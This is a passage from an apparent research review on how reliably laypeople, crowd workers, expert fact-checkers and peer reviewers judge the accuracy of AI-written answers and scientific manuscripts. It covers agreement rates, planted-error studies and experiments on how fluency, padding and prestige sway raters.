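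Raters also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave to 13 in the third. The third-wave figure includes three groups with AI help, which made people slower, so it doesn't show exactly how long unaided raters took. If unaided raters also spent more time on each sentence, some of the improvement came from effort rather than skill.

### Judging an answer by reading it

Many people who judge AI answers never look anything up. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested 300 laypeople on medical answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, published in NEJM AI in 2025. They took 150 patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers used these ratings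 to class 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a tube that drains air from around the collapsed lung. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Both replies are easy to follow, and a reader without medical training would find little in either to show which is right.

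In one experiment, 96 participants each read ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. On a five-point trust scale, the low-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85. Participants were about equally willing to follow the advice in both. None of these differences between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers was statistically significant.

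If we take "valid" to mean "correct", participants wrongly accepted 87% of the poor AI answers and wrongly rejected 5% of the good ones. On an equal mix of the two, they would have been right 54% of the time ((95 + 13) / 2), barely better than chance.

That estimate is probably too harsh, because "low accuracy" covered more than wrong answers. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" fell in that class, even if no physician had called it inaccurate. The physicians also knew they were rating AI answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six others who didn't know saw no significant difference. Some answers may have been classed as low accuracy because physicians distrusted AI.

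The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and real patients might read more carefully. The experiment also used GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to apply to newer models because those can still produce false statements, but the experiment didn't test whether laypeople would notice the newer models' rarer errors.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had firmer gold labels because they created the errors themselves. They used ChatGPT to write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: a genuine one, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. They checked the genuine answers against outside sources. One question asked what colour the sun is when seen from space. The genuine answer was white, the minor fabrication was a "pale violet hue", and the major fabrication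 was that the sun is neon green and that space agencies closely guard this secret.

Each of 419 people on Prolific rated six genuine answers, six major fabrications and six minor fabrications on a scale from completely inaccurate to completely accurate. They judged 72% of the genuine answers correctly, but only 53% of the major fabrications and 29% of the minor ones, an average of 51%.

Many participants were probably unsure about the minor fabrications rather than convinced by them, since they rated them 3.21 out of 5 on average, close to the middle of the scale. They still rated genuine answers higher, at 3.99, and major fabrications lower, at 2.43. Afterwards, 71% said they had spotted fabrications by their unverifiable claims and 58% mentioned logical errors, but a plausible false detail, such as the wrong color for the sun, has neither.

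Half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. They identified 32% of minor fabrications and 57% of major ones, compared with 25% and 48% in the group without the warning. The two groups rated genuine answers almost the same. The warning therefore improved participants' judgment instead of just making them more suspicious, though those who saw it still missed most minor fabrications.

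### Questions that a search doesn't settle

Web access helps only when a rater can find the relevant source and understand it. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA, a test from 2024, as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". Highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Specialists who had a doctorate in the field or were working towards one got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

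GPQA measures how well people answer questions, not how well they judge someone else's answers, but its results suggest how non-experts would do as raters. A non-expert who accepted a model's answer only when it matched the one she had worked out herself would accept correct answers 34% of the time. If her mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, she would accept incorrect answers 22% of the time, so her verdict would be very weak evidence of whether the model was right.

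Models have since overtaken both groups. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of 198 questions, when the test came out. By September 2026 the best score was 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, and the company had stopped running the test on new models. The human scores of 65% and 34% are for the full set, although Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists them for Diamond. The Diamond questions are those that both specialists answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so selecting them widens the gap between the two groups.

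Even specialists can struggle when checking a claim means reading across many papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each participant proposed questions in an area where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The team hid claims with known answers among the others and told participants they had to pass hidden tests to get full pay. The participants judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

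Four-fifths of those hidden claims contained a planted error. Even if the specialists mislabelled every correct claim, they must also have mislabelled about a quarter of the false ones. The planted errors copied mistakes that models make, such as citing the wrong source or stretching a finding to cases it didn't cover. A rater can confirm that the cited paper exists and covers the right topic, and still miss these errors.

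### Crowd labels against AI checkers

Before the Gemini study, Wei and colleagues (2024) had found evidence that an AI checker might outperform paid raters. Their program, SAFE, uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts and check each one with web searches. They sampled cases where SAFE disagreed with existing labels from crowd workers, and SAFE was right in most of them.

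Winning disputes is enough to establish which side is more accurate, because both sides are equally right or wrong wherever they agree. If they disagree on a share d of the facts and the AI wins a share w of those disputes, its lead in accuracy is

d × (2w − 1).

If the AI and the human raters disagree on 20% of facts and the AI is right in 75% of those disagreements, its accuracy is ten percentage points higher than theirs. This doesn't show how accurate either is, since they could share any number of mistakes on the other 80%.

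In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took two long factual answers that a model had written to each question and inserted factual errors into one of them. They asked three non-experts which answer they preferred. When the non-experts chose one, they picked the answer without the inserted errors 76.8% of the time.

But they called a tie in 18% of cases, so they identified the better answer in only about 63% of all pairs. Settling the ties with a coin toss would bring this to 72%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the better answer 63% of the time with a simple instruction and 78% with a more detailed one. Adding a fact-checking tool based on SAFE raised these figures to 81% and 80%. The more detailed instruction alone helped GPT-4o about as much as adding the tool to the simple one. The study didn't test whether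 better instructions would also have helped the human raters.

SAFE is no longer a strong standard. Huang and colleagues' newer checker, which reads whole documents instead of search snippets, beat it by 27.5 percentage points on claims from research reports. AI checkers helped revise that test's labels, which may have favoured similar checkers. The crowd workers who did worse than SAFE in 2024 would now be compared with a much better checker, at least on technical claims.

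### Why crowds do better with news

Lay raters' best-known success is in checking news. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and each person rated 20 articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in detail.

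The three professionals all put an article in the same category, such as true or misleading, only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62. The average score from eight laypeople who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

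This comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three professional fact-checkers' scores contains less noise than one fact-checker's scores. If the scores of every pair of fact-checkers correlate at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker's scores should correlate with the average of the other three at 0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3), or about 0.72. By that standard, 22 laypeople came close to matching one additional fact-checker.

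Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could separate true articles from the rest. When 26 laypeople rated a random true article and a random article that wasn't true, they rated the true one higher 86% of the time. When they labeled each article as true or not true, they were right 83% of the time if the professionals were unanimous and 74% if they weren't. These figures are close to those for the sentences from Gemini, even though the news raters did no research.

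News headlines may be easier to judge than chatbot answers because they offer more clues. They often concern public events that raters have already heard about, and the publisher's name is some guide to reliability, although it improved the crowd's results only slightly. False news also tends to be surprising or one-sided. A wrong sentence in a chatbot's answer usually has the same tone as the correct sentences around it, and the chatbot's name doesn't help raters tell them apart. Nahar and colleagues note that earlier studies found people better at recognising fake news than real news, while their own participants were much better at recognising genuine AI answers than fabricated ones.

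The crowd's score was also an average of many ratings, and a developer who collects one or two labels per answer doesn't get the benefit of averaging. A crowd's ability to rank headlines doesn't help much with a single technical claim that hardly any of its members understand.

### Look-up, time and practice

Whether a claim can be looked up seems to matter more than how long a rater spends on it. Extra time doesn't help much if the rater can't recognise the right source. The raters in the first Gemini wave were 75% accurate after about two and a half minutes per sentence, while GPQA's non-experts got 34% right after half an hour. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the Gemini task had two outcomes and GPQA had four options, but the Gemini raters were well above chance and GPQA's non-experts were only nine points above it.

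Time probably matters for claims that a search can settle. Nahar and colleagues' participants took a median of just under 16 minutes for the whole survey, which leaves less than a minute for each answer. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to compare AI answers on qualities such as coherence and coverage, at about 36 seconds per judgment. The study left out factual correctness because judging it requires comparing answers closely with the sources.

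Careful checking costs far more. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked each claim from AI answers and recorded the web page and passage that supported their verdict, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. At the $12 an hour that Nahar and colleagues paid, that would buy 37 minutes of a rater's time. Two more annotators later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The new annotators received the passages that the first ones had found, so this agreement shows that people judge the same evidence similarly but doesn't show that they would have found it themselves.

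Judging long texts also requires sustained attention. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of AI-written summaries, the researchers screened their crowd workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% of the workers passed the check, which was meant to be simple and visible. The researchers concluded that crowd workers were unsuitable for judging long inputs on partly subjective criteria. Rating one sentence at a time, as in the Gemini study, partly avoids this problem, but someone has to divide the answer into sentences and pay for a verdict on each.

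Feeling familiar with a subject is no substitute for practice, which may teach people how to search and when to doubt a source. *The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 experiment on people who used a chatbot to find information, measured how often they reached the right answer after the chatbot had given a wrong one. Those who trusted the chatbot more did worse, as did those who rated themselves more familiar with the topic. This is a problem for any project that relies on raters to skip questions beyond their knowledge, because the people most likely to be misled may not realise they should.

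## Duplicate reviews and planted errors: how reliable expert reviewers are

The specialists who checked claims in AI-written research reports judged only 60.8% of them correctly, even though training in a subject should prevent many of the mistakes that lay raters make. Research on peer review has tested experts on a much larger scale, using duplicate reviews to measure how consistent reviewers are and errors planted in manuscripts to measure false acceptance.

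### Agreement between journal reviewers

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34 and kappa of 0.17 for journal reviewers. The kappa may be lower partly because ordinary kappa counts "accept" versus "minor revisions" as a complete disagreement, while the ICC counts it as a small one.

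The true ICC could be below 0.34. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies tend to get published only when they find a lot of it. Their alternative calculation, which gives large studies more weight, puts the ICC at 0.23. However, the way they combined the results pushes the average down. Nine of the 44 results were ordinary correlations, and a correlation equals the ICC when reviewers use a scale in the same way. But the researchers took the square root of each ICC, averaged all the results and squared the average, so a correlation of 0.4 counted the same as an ICC of 0.16.

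Reviewers in the natural sciences agreed with each other no more than those in the social sciences, and hiding authors' names made no clear difference. Agreement was also no higher in the 2000s than in the 1970s, according to *The present and future of peer review*. *Structured peer review* cites data from the publisher Elsevier on 7.2 million manuscripts from 2019 to 2021, in which reviewers made the same recommendation in the first round only 30% of the time. If reviewers had four options and used them equally often, two choosing at random would match 25% of the time.

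*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* disputes the pessimistic interpretation of such figures. The study examined a German medical journal and replaced Cohen's kappa with a different correction for chance. By that measure, reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection. The argument has some merit, because kappa can be low even for accurate raters when most verdicts are the same. But the highest accuracy reviewers could have depends only on how often they give the same verdict, so changing the correction for chance can't raise it.

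### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS has tested the reliability of entire decisions as well as single reviews. In 2014 and 2021, the conference gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran the second experiment as programme chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* Each copy of a paper had its own area chair and almost always at least three reviewers, none of whom knew that another copy existed.

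If two committees each accept a share *a* of papers at random, they will disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers on average, so by chance alone they would have disagreed on 35.1%. They disagreed on 23.0%.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers given to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
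| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Highest possible mean accuracy | 87.0% | 88.5% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest and kappa was 0.31, so there is no sign that the process became more consistent between the two experiments.

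The result in the last row drew the most public attention in 2014, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021), whose authors ran that year's experiment. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. If both committees had chosen at random at the conference's usual acceptance rate of 23.5%, the second would have accepted only 23.5% of the first's choices, so the real committees did clearly better than chance.

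The ceiling of 88.5% is a best case. As a rough estimate, if 22.7% of papers deserve acceptance and the committees' mistakes are independent, each committee would have to accept about 68% of the deserving papers and 9% of the others to produce the observed splits. It would then be right about 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a committee that rejected everything.

Discussion did little to increase agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. With three reviewers per committee, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that a single reviewer's score had a reliability of about 0.31, close to the average for journals.

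The two committees agreed least about the very best papers. One picked 29 for a talk or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Raters may have similar trouble comparing two good answers, because the difference is small.

Many of the other splits were also close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of split papers what had happened, they said in 48% of responses that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if a split counts as agreement whenever a chair had marked the decision as one that could move towards the other committee's. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

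### Disagreement about validity

The NeurIPS committees may often have split over originality or significance rather than correctness. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that even co-authors, who know their joint papers equally well, disagreed about a third of the time on which was better. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* suggests that the scientific record may be relatively safe from errors if reviewers disagree mainly about matters other than rigour.

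The journal PLOS ONE tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid and to ignore its importance. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) analysed the journal's reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012 and found an inter-rater reliability of only 0.19. If arguments about importance caused most disagreement between reviewers, these reviewers should have been much more consistent than usual.

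Teplitskiy and colleagues compare that figure with a typical range of 0.10 to 0.40 and cite both averages from the 48-study meta-analysis. The figure is far below the average ICC of 0.34 and slightly above the average kappa of 0.17. The ICC is the fairer comparison because it treats neighbouring recommendations as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. Their main measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was set up to do the same. Compared with the ICC, PLOS ONE's reviewers were no more consistent than others and perhaps less consistent.

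Some of the disagreement between reviewers may not be about validity. Reviewers scored manuscripts from 1 for "reject" to 4 for "accept", and two people can agree that a study is sound but differ on how much rewriting it needs. PLOS ONE also requires clear writing and compliance with its data rules. In the records the researchers used, 3% of decisions had been changed at random to protect privacy, but this would have lowered the reliability by a few hundredths at most.

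Teplitskiy and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which reviewers rated methods separately from significance or interest to readers, and agreed no more about the methods than about the rest. Together, this evidence makes it hard to attribute most disagreement to differing views of a paper's importance, because reviewers also often disagree about whether the research is sound.

One reason may be that scientists in different camps trust different methods. At PLOS ONE, reviewers' scores rose by about 0.11 points for each step closer they were to an author in the co-authorship network, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Reviewers two steps away were more generous than those further off, although neither group had much to gain from favouritism. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore suspect that closer reviewers gave higher scores because they shared the author's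 views about what counts as good science. If so, two reviewers from the same camp would agree more often without being more accurate.

### Grant applications and research proposals

Grant reviewers judge plans, so they have no results to check. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gives single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 for the sciences and about 0.23 for medical research. It also mentions two studies that found more agreement, one of which used a different method and reported 0.80. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) report that correlations between grant reviewers are often between 0.2 and 0.4. They attribute this mainly to reviewers weighing criteria differently, not to incompetence.

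Choosing reviewers by their background may not improve agreement much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They looked at whether agreement varied with factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, and most of the effects they found were small.

Reliability can also be low because the proposals are similar in quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) examined the measure in *When zero may not be zero*, in response to a study that found zero reliability among reviewers of top-quality proposals. Suppose the variance between proposals is 1 and the variance between reviewers of the same proposal is 2, which gives an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.33. If a funder keeps only the best proposals and the variance between them falls to 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.05, even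 though the reviewers are as precise as before. Raters' ICC could fall in the same way when a model improves and its answers become more alike in quality.

Experts in AI safety had similar trouble agreeing in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each person's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, whom that person had not spoken to.

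These preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion, about the rate expected by chance, and 49% of the time after it. Agreement was clearly above chance only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher held the preference with "strong" confidence after discussion. Those preferences matched 68% of the time.

The published test uses an even more select group of 92 pairs. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart with strong confidence, and that researcher's preference became the gold label. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

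The 77% agreement rate comes from 85 pairs, so its margin of error is at least nine points, and more because the same proposals recur in several pairs. Often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team simulated a comparison by drawing one outside score for each. If each pair has one correct answer, 77% agreement means the labels and the outside judgments can average at most 88.5% accuracy. For the unfiltered preferences, the maximum is 76.5%, and the estimated accuracy is about 62% if the judges are independent and equally skilled.

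Developers could also filter correctness labels by confidence, since this doesn't require gold labels, but here it meant discarding most of the data. The remaining cases were the easier ones, so the 77% is weak evidence of how well experts judge an ordinary pair of proposals.

More time might have helped. The schedule gave reviewers about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

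Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the apparent causes of disagreement in the researchers' recorded discussions. Differences over how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality accounted for 21%, and different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, accounted for 23%. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. At least a quarter of the disagreements therefore came from mistakes or missing knowledge, slightly more than came from differences in values.

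### Errors planted on purpose

Planting errors in a paper shows what reviewers miss, even when they all agree. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it to established reviewers. No reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

In a larger experiment, Schroter and colleagues (2008) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials, which compare treatments by assigning patients to them at random. They sent the reports to just over 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ, and between 418 and 522 people reviewed each one. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the report where they did worst and about 3 in the one where they did best, so they missed between two-thirds and 71% of the major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised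 controlled trials* cites the same experiment as evidence that reviewers are not usually good at detecting major flaws in trials.

The number of errors reviewers found varied more than chance would explain. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of noticing each error, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 errors. It was actually 1.9, so some reviewers were better or tried harder. Even so, no reviewer in the planted-error studies that *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reviews found every error, and some found none.

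Several reviewers should catch more errors than one reviewer would, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each of the nine errors, three independent reviewers will together find 5.8 on average, and ten will find almost all. Now suppose that five errors are fairly easy to spot, with a 50% chance of detection, and four are very hard, with a 2% chance. A single reviewer still finds 2.6 on average, but three find only 4.6 and ten find 5.7, because the additional reviewers mostly find the same easy errors.

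A reviewer's report is also an imperfect record of what the reviewer noticed. Someone who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection and stop reading closely, since a third wouldn't change the outcome. This makes reviewers look less observant than they are. On the other hand, researchers can plant only errors that show in the text, and a manuscript that accurately describes invented data may contain none.

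A reviewer who misses 71% of errors won't necessarily accept 71% of bad papers, because a paper with several errors gives the reviewer several chances to find one. If a paper had nine major errors and the reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each, the reviewer would miss all nine only 5% of the time. If the paper had one major error, the reviewer would miss it 71% of the time, and three reviewers would all miss it 36% of the time. An AI answer whose only error is a wrong drug dose is like the paper with one error, because a rater who misses the dose has no other error to catch.

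### Different reviewers, different faults

If each reviewer notices only some of a paper's faults, two reviewers can disagree because they noticed different ones. Bornmann and colleagues quote researchers who consider such disagreement healthy. One argues that too much agreement means an editor has chosen reviewers who are too similar. Another says that pairing a generalist with a specialist may lower agreement but still improve the judgment. *The present and future of peer review* questions this view, noting that editors rarely ask reviewers to apply different criteria and that productive scientific disagreements usually take place in public, after publication.

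Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They took 82 papers with public peer reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, and split the reviews into separate criticisms, each about one aspect of a paper. They also had three AI models review the original manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 human and AI criticisms of papers in their own subfields.

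Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review of the same paper. The figure rose to 43.8% when any two criticisms of the same part of the paper counted as a match. An AI model did the matching, and the researchers corrected for its error rate. The scientists judged most of the human criticisms to be correct, so reviewers were largely finding different real faults.

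The overlap fits the planted-error results well. If each reviewer independently notices 29% of the faults, then 29% of one reviewer's points should appear in another's report. The match may be partly coincidence, because real reviews also contain requests and suggestions that a second reviewer could reasonably leave out.

The same thing happened at NeurIPS, where in some split decisions one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had not. The conference normally accepted a duplicated paper if either committee did, but it rejected four such papers because of a fatal flaw. Flaws that both committees missed would not have shown up in the experiment.

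If reviewers disagree because they notice different faults, their disagreement is less worrying for a journal, where an editor who reads every report can combine their findings. Anyone relying on one reviewer's approval may miss faults that another would have found. A majority vote would make this worse by overruling a rater who was the only one to find an error. Developers could avoid some of this by asking raters to write down the errors they find, so that someone can check them, instead of recording only a verdict.

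### When the criticism is wrong

Reviewers can also object to something that is right, which is a false rejection. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the scientists marked a criticism as correct if the problem was real and clearly stated. They also judged whether the criticism was significant and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it.

| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Judged correct, significant and well supported |
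|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The graders themselves chose each paper's top-rated and lowest-rated human reviewer, so part of the gap between those two rows comes from that selection. Human reviews contained 8.8 criticisms on average. At these rates, a typical review would include between 0.7 and 1.8 mistaken criticisms, while the manuscripts averaged 8,820 words and must have made hundreds of claims. Expert reviewers therefore wrongly reject a very small share of claims compared with the share of planted errors they miss, and their mistakes are mostly false acceptances.

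The three AI models, which all now have successors, made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often significant. A common mistake was claiming that a paper lacked something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, criticised an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. The models were also more likely than people to do tedious checks such as reading the authors' code. About a quarter of their criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and graders judged 82% of those correct.

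Adding a second AI reviewer brought less variety than adding a second human. When the researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, 20.9% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3.4% from two humans. The AI reviewers were limited to their five main points, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Together, three AI reviewers raised 46.3% of the points human reviewers had made.

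The experts' grades contain errors too. Two scientists graded the same 908 criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. These figures imply that each scientist marked about 89% of the criticisms as correct, and that when one marked a criticism as incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

Because the graders agreed 85.8% of the time, their average accuracy could be at most 92.9%. If their mistakes were independent and equally common on right and wrong criticisms, they were about 92% accurate. Under those assumptions, a reviewer who was always right would have scored only 92%, almost exactly what the top-rated humans got. Even with specialists as graders, then, the study can't reliably distinguish an excellent reviewer from a perfect one. The lowest-rated humans' 79% would correspond to a true score of about 84%.

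### From manuscripts to chatbot answers

Agreement rates from peer review apply better to preference labels than to correctness labels, because raters have less to disagree about in a single factual claim. The results on missed errors apply more directly to correctness labels. Reviewers miss errors partly because they have limited time and attention, and because a wrong statement can look just like a right one. Raters face the same problems and know less than reviewers, but they read shorter texts. The answers that GlobalLogic's workers judged were about 500 words long, less than a sixteenth of the length of the average manuscript in the study by Kim and colleagues.

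These differences seem to roughly cancel out in the evidence so far. Laypeople in Nahar and colleagues' experiment missed 71% of minor fabrications and 47% of major ones in short general-knowledge answers, while medical reviewers missed about 70% of major errors in full trial reports. The laypeople had an easier task, because the researchers asked them directly how accurate each answer was. A layperson reading a long technical answer would lack the reviewers' knowledge and also have more text to check than the laypeople in the experiment, so they would probably do worse than either group.

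Splitting an answer into individual claims may improve accuracy for experts as well as for lay raters. The specialists who checked claims from AI-written reports missed between 24% and 49% of the false ones, depending on how many true claims they also mislabelled. That is a high rate for people judging their own field, but it is lower than the reviewers' rate, even though the errors imitated ones that models make.

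Experts' low rate of false rejection is less likely to carry over to non-expert raters. A peer reviewer has to explain each objection to an editor and to authors who can reply, which discourages careless objections. Raters who only tick a box don't have to explain a rejection, and Nahar and colleagues' participants failed to recognise 28% of the genuine answers as accurate.

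## Experiments on fluency, length, confidence and prestige

Agreement studies can't measure how much a text's presentation sways raters, because raters who agree may be responding to the content, the presentation, or both. Some researchers have separated the two by changing only how a text looks, or whose name is on it, and randomly assigning people to see one version. Both versions make the same claims, so a difference in ratings too large for chance must come from the changed presentation or name.

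Such an experiment also puts limits on raters' accuracy without gold labels. If a share a of raters accept one version of a text and a share b accept the other, their average accuracy is (a + b)/2 if the text is right and 1 − (a + b)/2 if it is wrong. For example, if 90% accept a polished version of an answer and 50% accept a clumsy one, their average accuracy is 70% if the answer is right and 30% if it is wrong. In either case, the average error rate is at least half the gap between a and b, so here it is at least 20%.

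### Language editing

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, tested how writing quality affects economists' judgments of papers, using 30 economics papers by doctoral students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper. One improved its structure and the other its sentences, and the students then checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Thirty economists each judged five papers in their original form and five others after editing. They didn't know that anyone had edited the papers, and only six of them guessed that the study was about writing.

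Eighteen writing experts, who judged only the prose, rated the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations better. The economists rated them 0.20 standard deviations better as papers, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, the economists put their chance of accepting a paper for a conference at 58.8% for the originals and 8.4 points higher for the edited versions, with a margin of error of about five points. They rated the writing itself only 0.20 standard deviations better in the edited versions, a difference that wasn't quite statistically significant. They may have mistaken some of the improvement in the prose for better economics.

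Confidence may have contributed in addition to clarity. The editors had a guideline to cut unnecessary hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue", so the edited papers probably sounded more certain.

The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is closer to a rater's working conditions than to a journal review. Someone who studies a paper for a day can judge it on more than its prose. The effect seemed larger for papers that were originally badly written (11.1 points on conference acceptance, against 5.8 for the better-written half), but the difference could easily be chance.

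In 1980, Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the easier-to-read versions, the opposite of what Feld and colleagues found. Their design is stronger because it used more papers, professional editors and whole texts instead of one section. But their economists judged overall quality, which legitimately includes clear writing, so their experiment doesn't show how often better prose would lead someone to accept a false claim.

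### Padding

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested how length affects people's judgments of peer reviews. They picked ten reviews from the NeurIPS 2022 conference and wrote a longer version of each that added nothing useful. They turned section headings into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 evaluators, all reviewers or senior reviewers of other papers at the conference, then scored either the original or the padded version of one review.

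The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. If we compare every score for a padded review with every score for its original and count ties as half, the padded version scored higher in 64% of cases, where 50% would mean length made no difference. Evaluators also rated the padded versions 0.83 points higher, on a five-point scale, for covering everything a review should.

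Padding a review raised its score for whether its claims were well supported by 0.31 points on the five-point scale, although the padding contained no new evidence. This is the result most directly relevant to correctness labels. The evaluators had relevant expertise and could consult the paper, so lay raters could well be more susceptible.

In a separate analysis of authors' ratings, reviews that recommended rejecting the author's own paper scored 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended accepting it, after adjusting for the reviews' length and quality. The effect of padding was therefore about 40% as large as that of a favourable verdict on the evaluator's own work. Goldberg and colleagues also cite several studies in which AI judges strongly preferred longer answers.

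### Famous and unknown authors

The best-known experiment on prestige, *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (Peters and Ceci, 1982), is one of the hardest to interpret. Peters and Ceci took 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, each from a different journal. They replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized the resubmissions. Nine articles received a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

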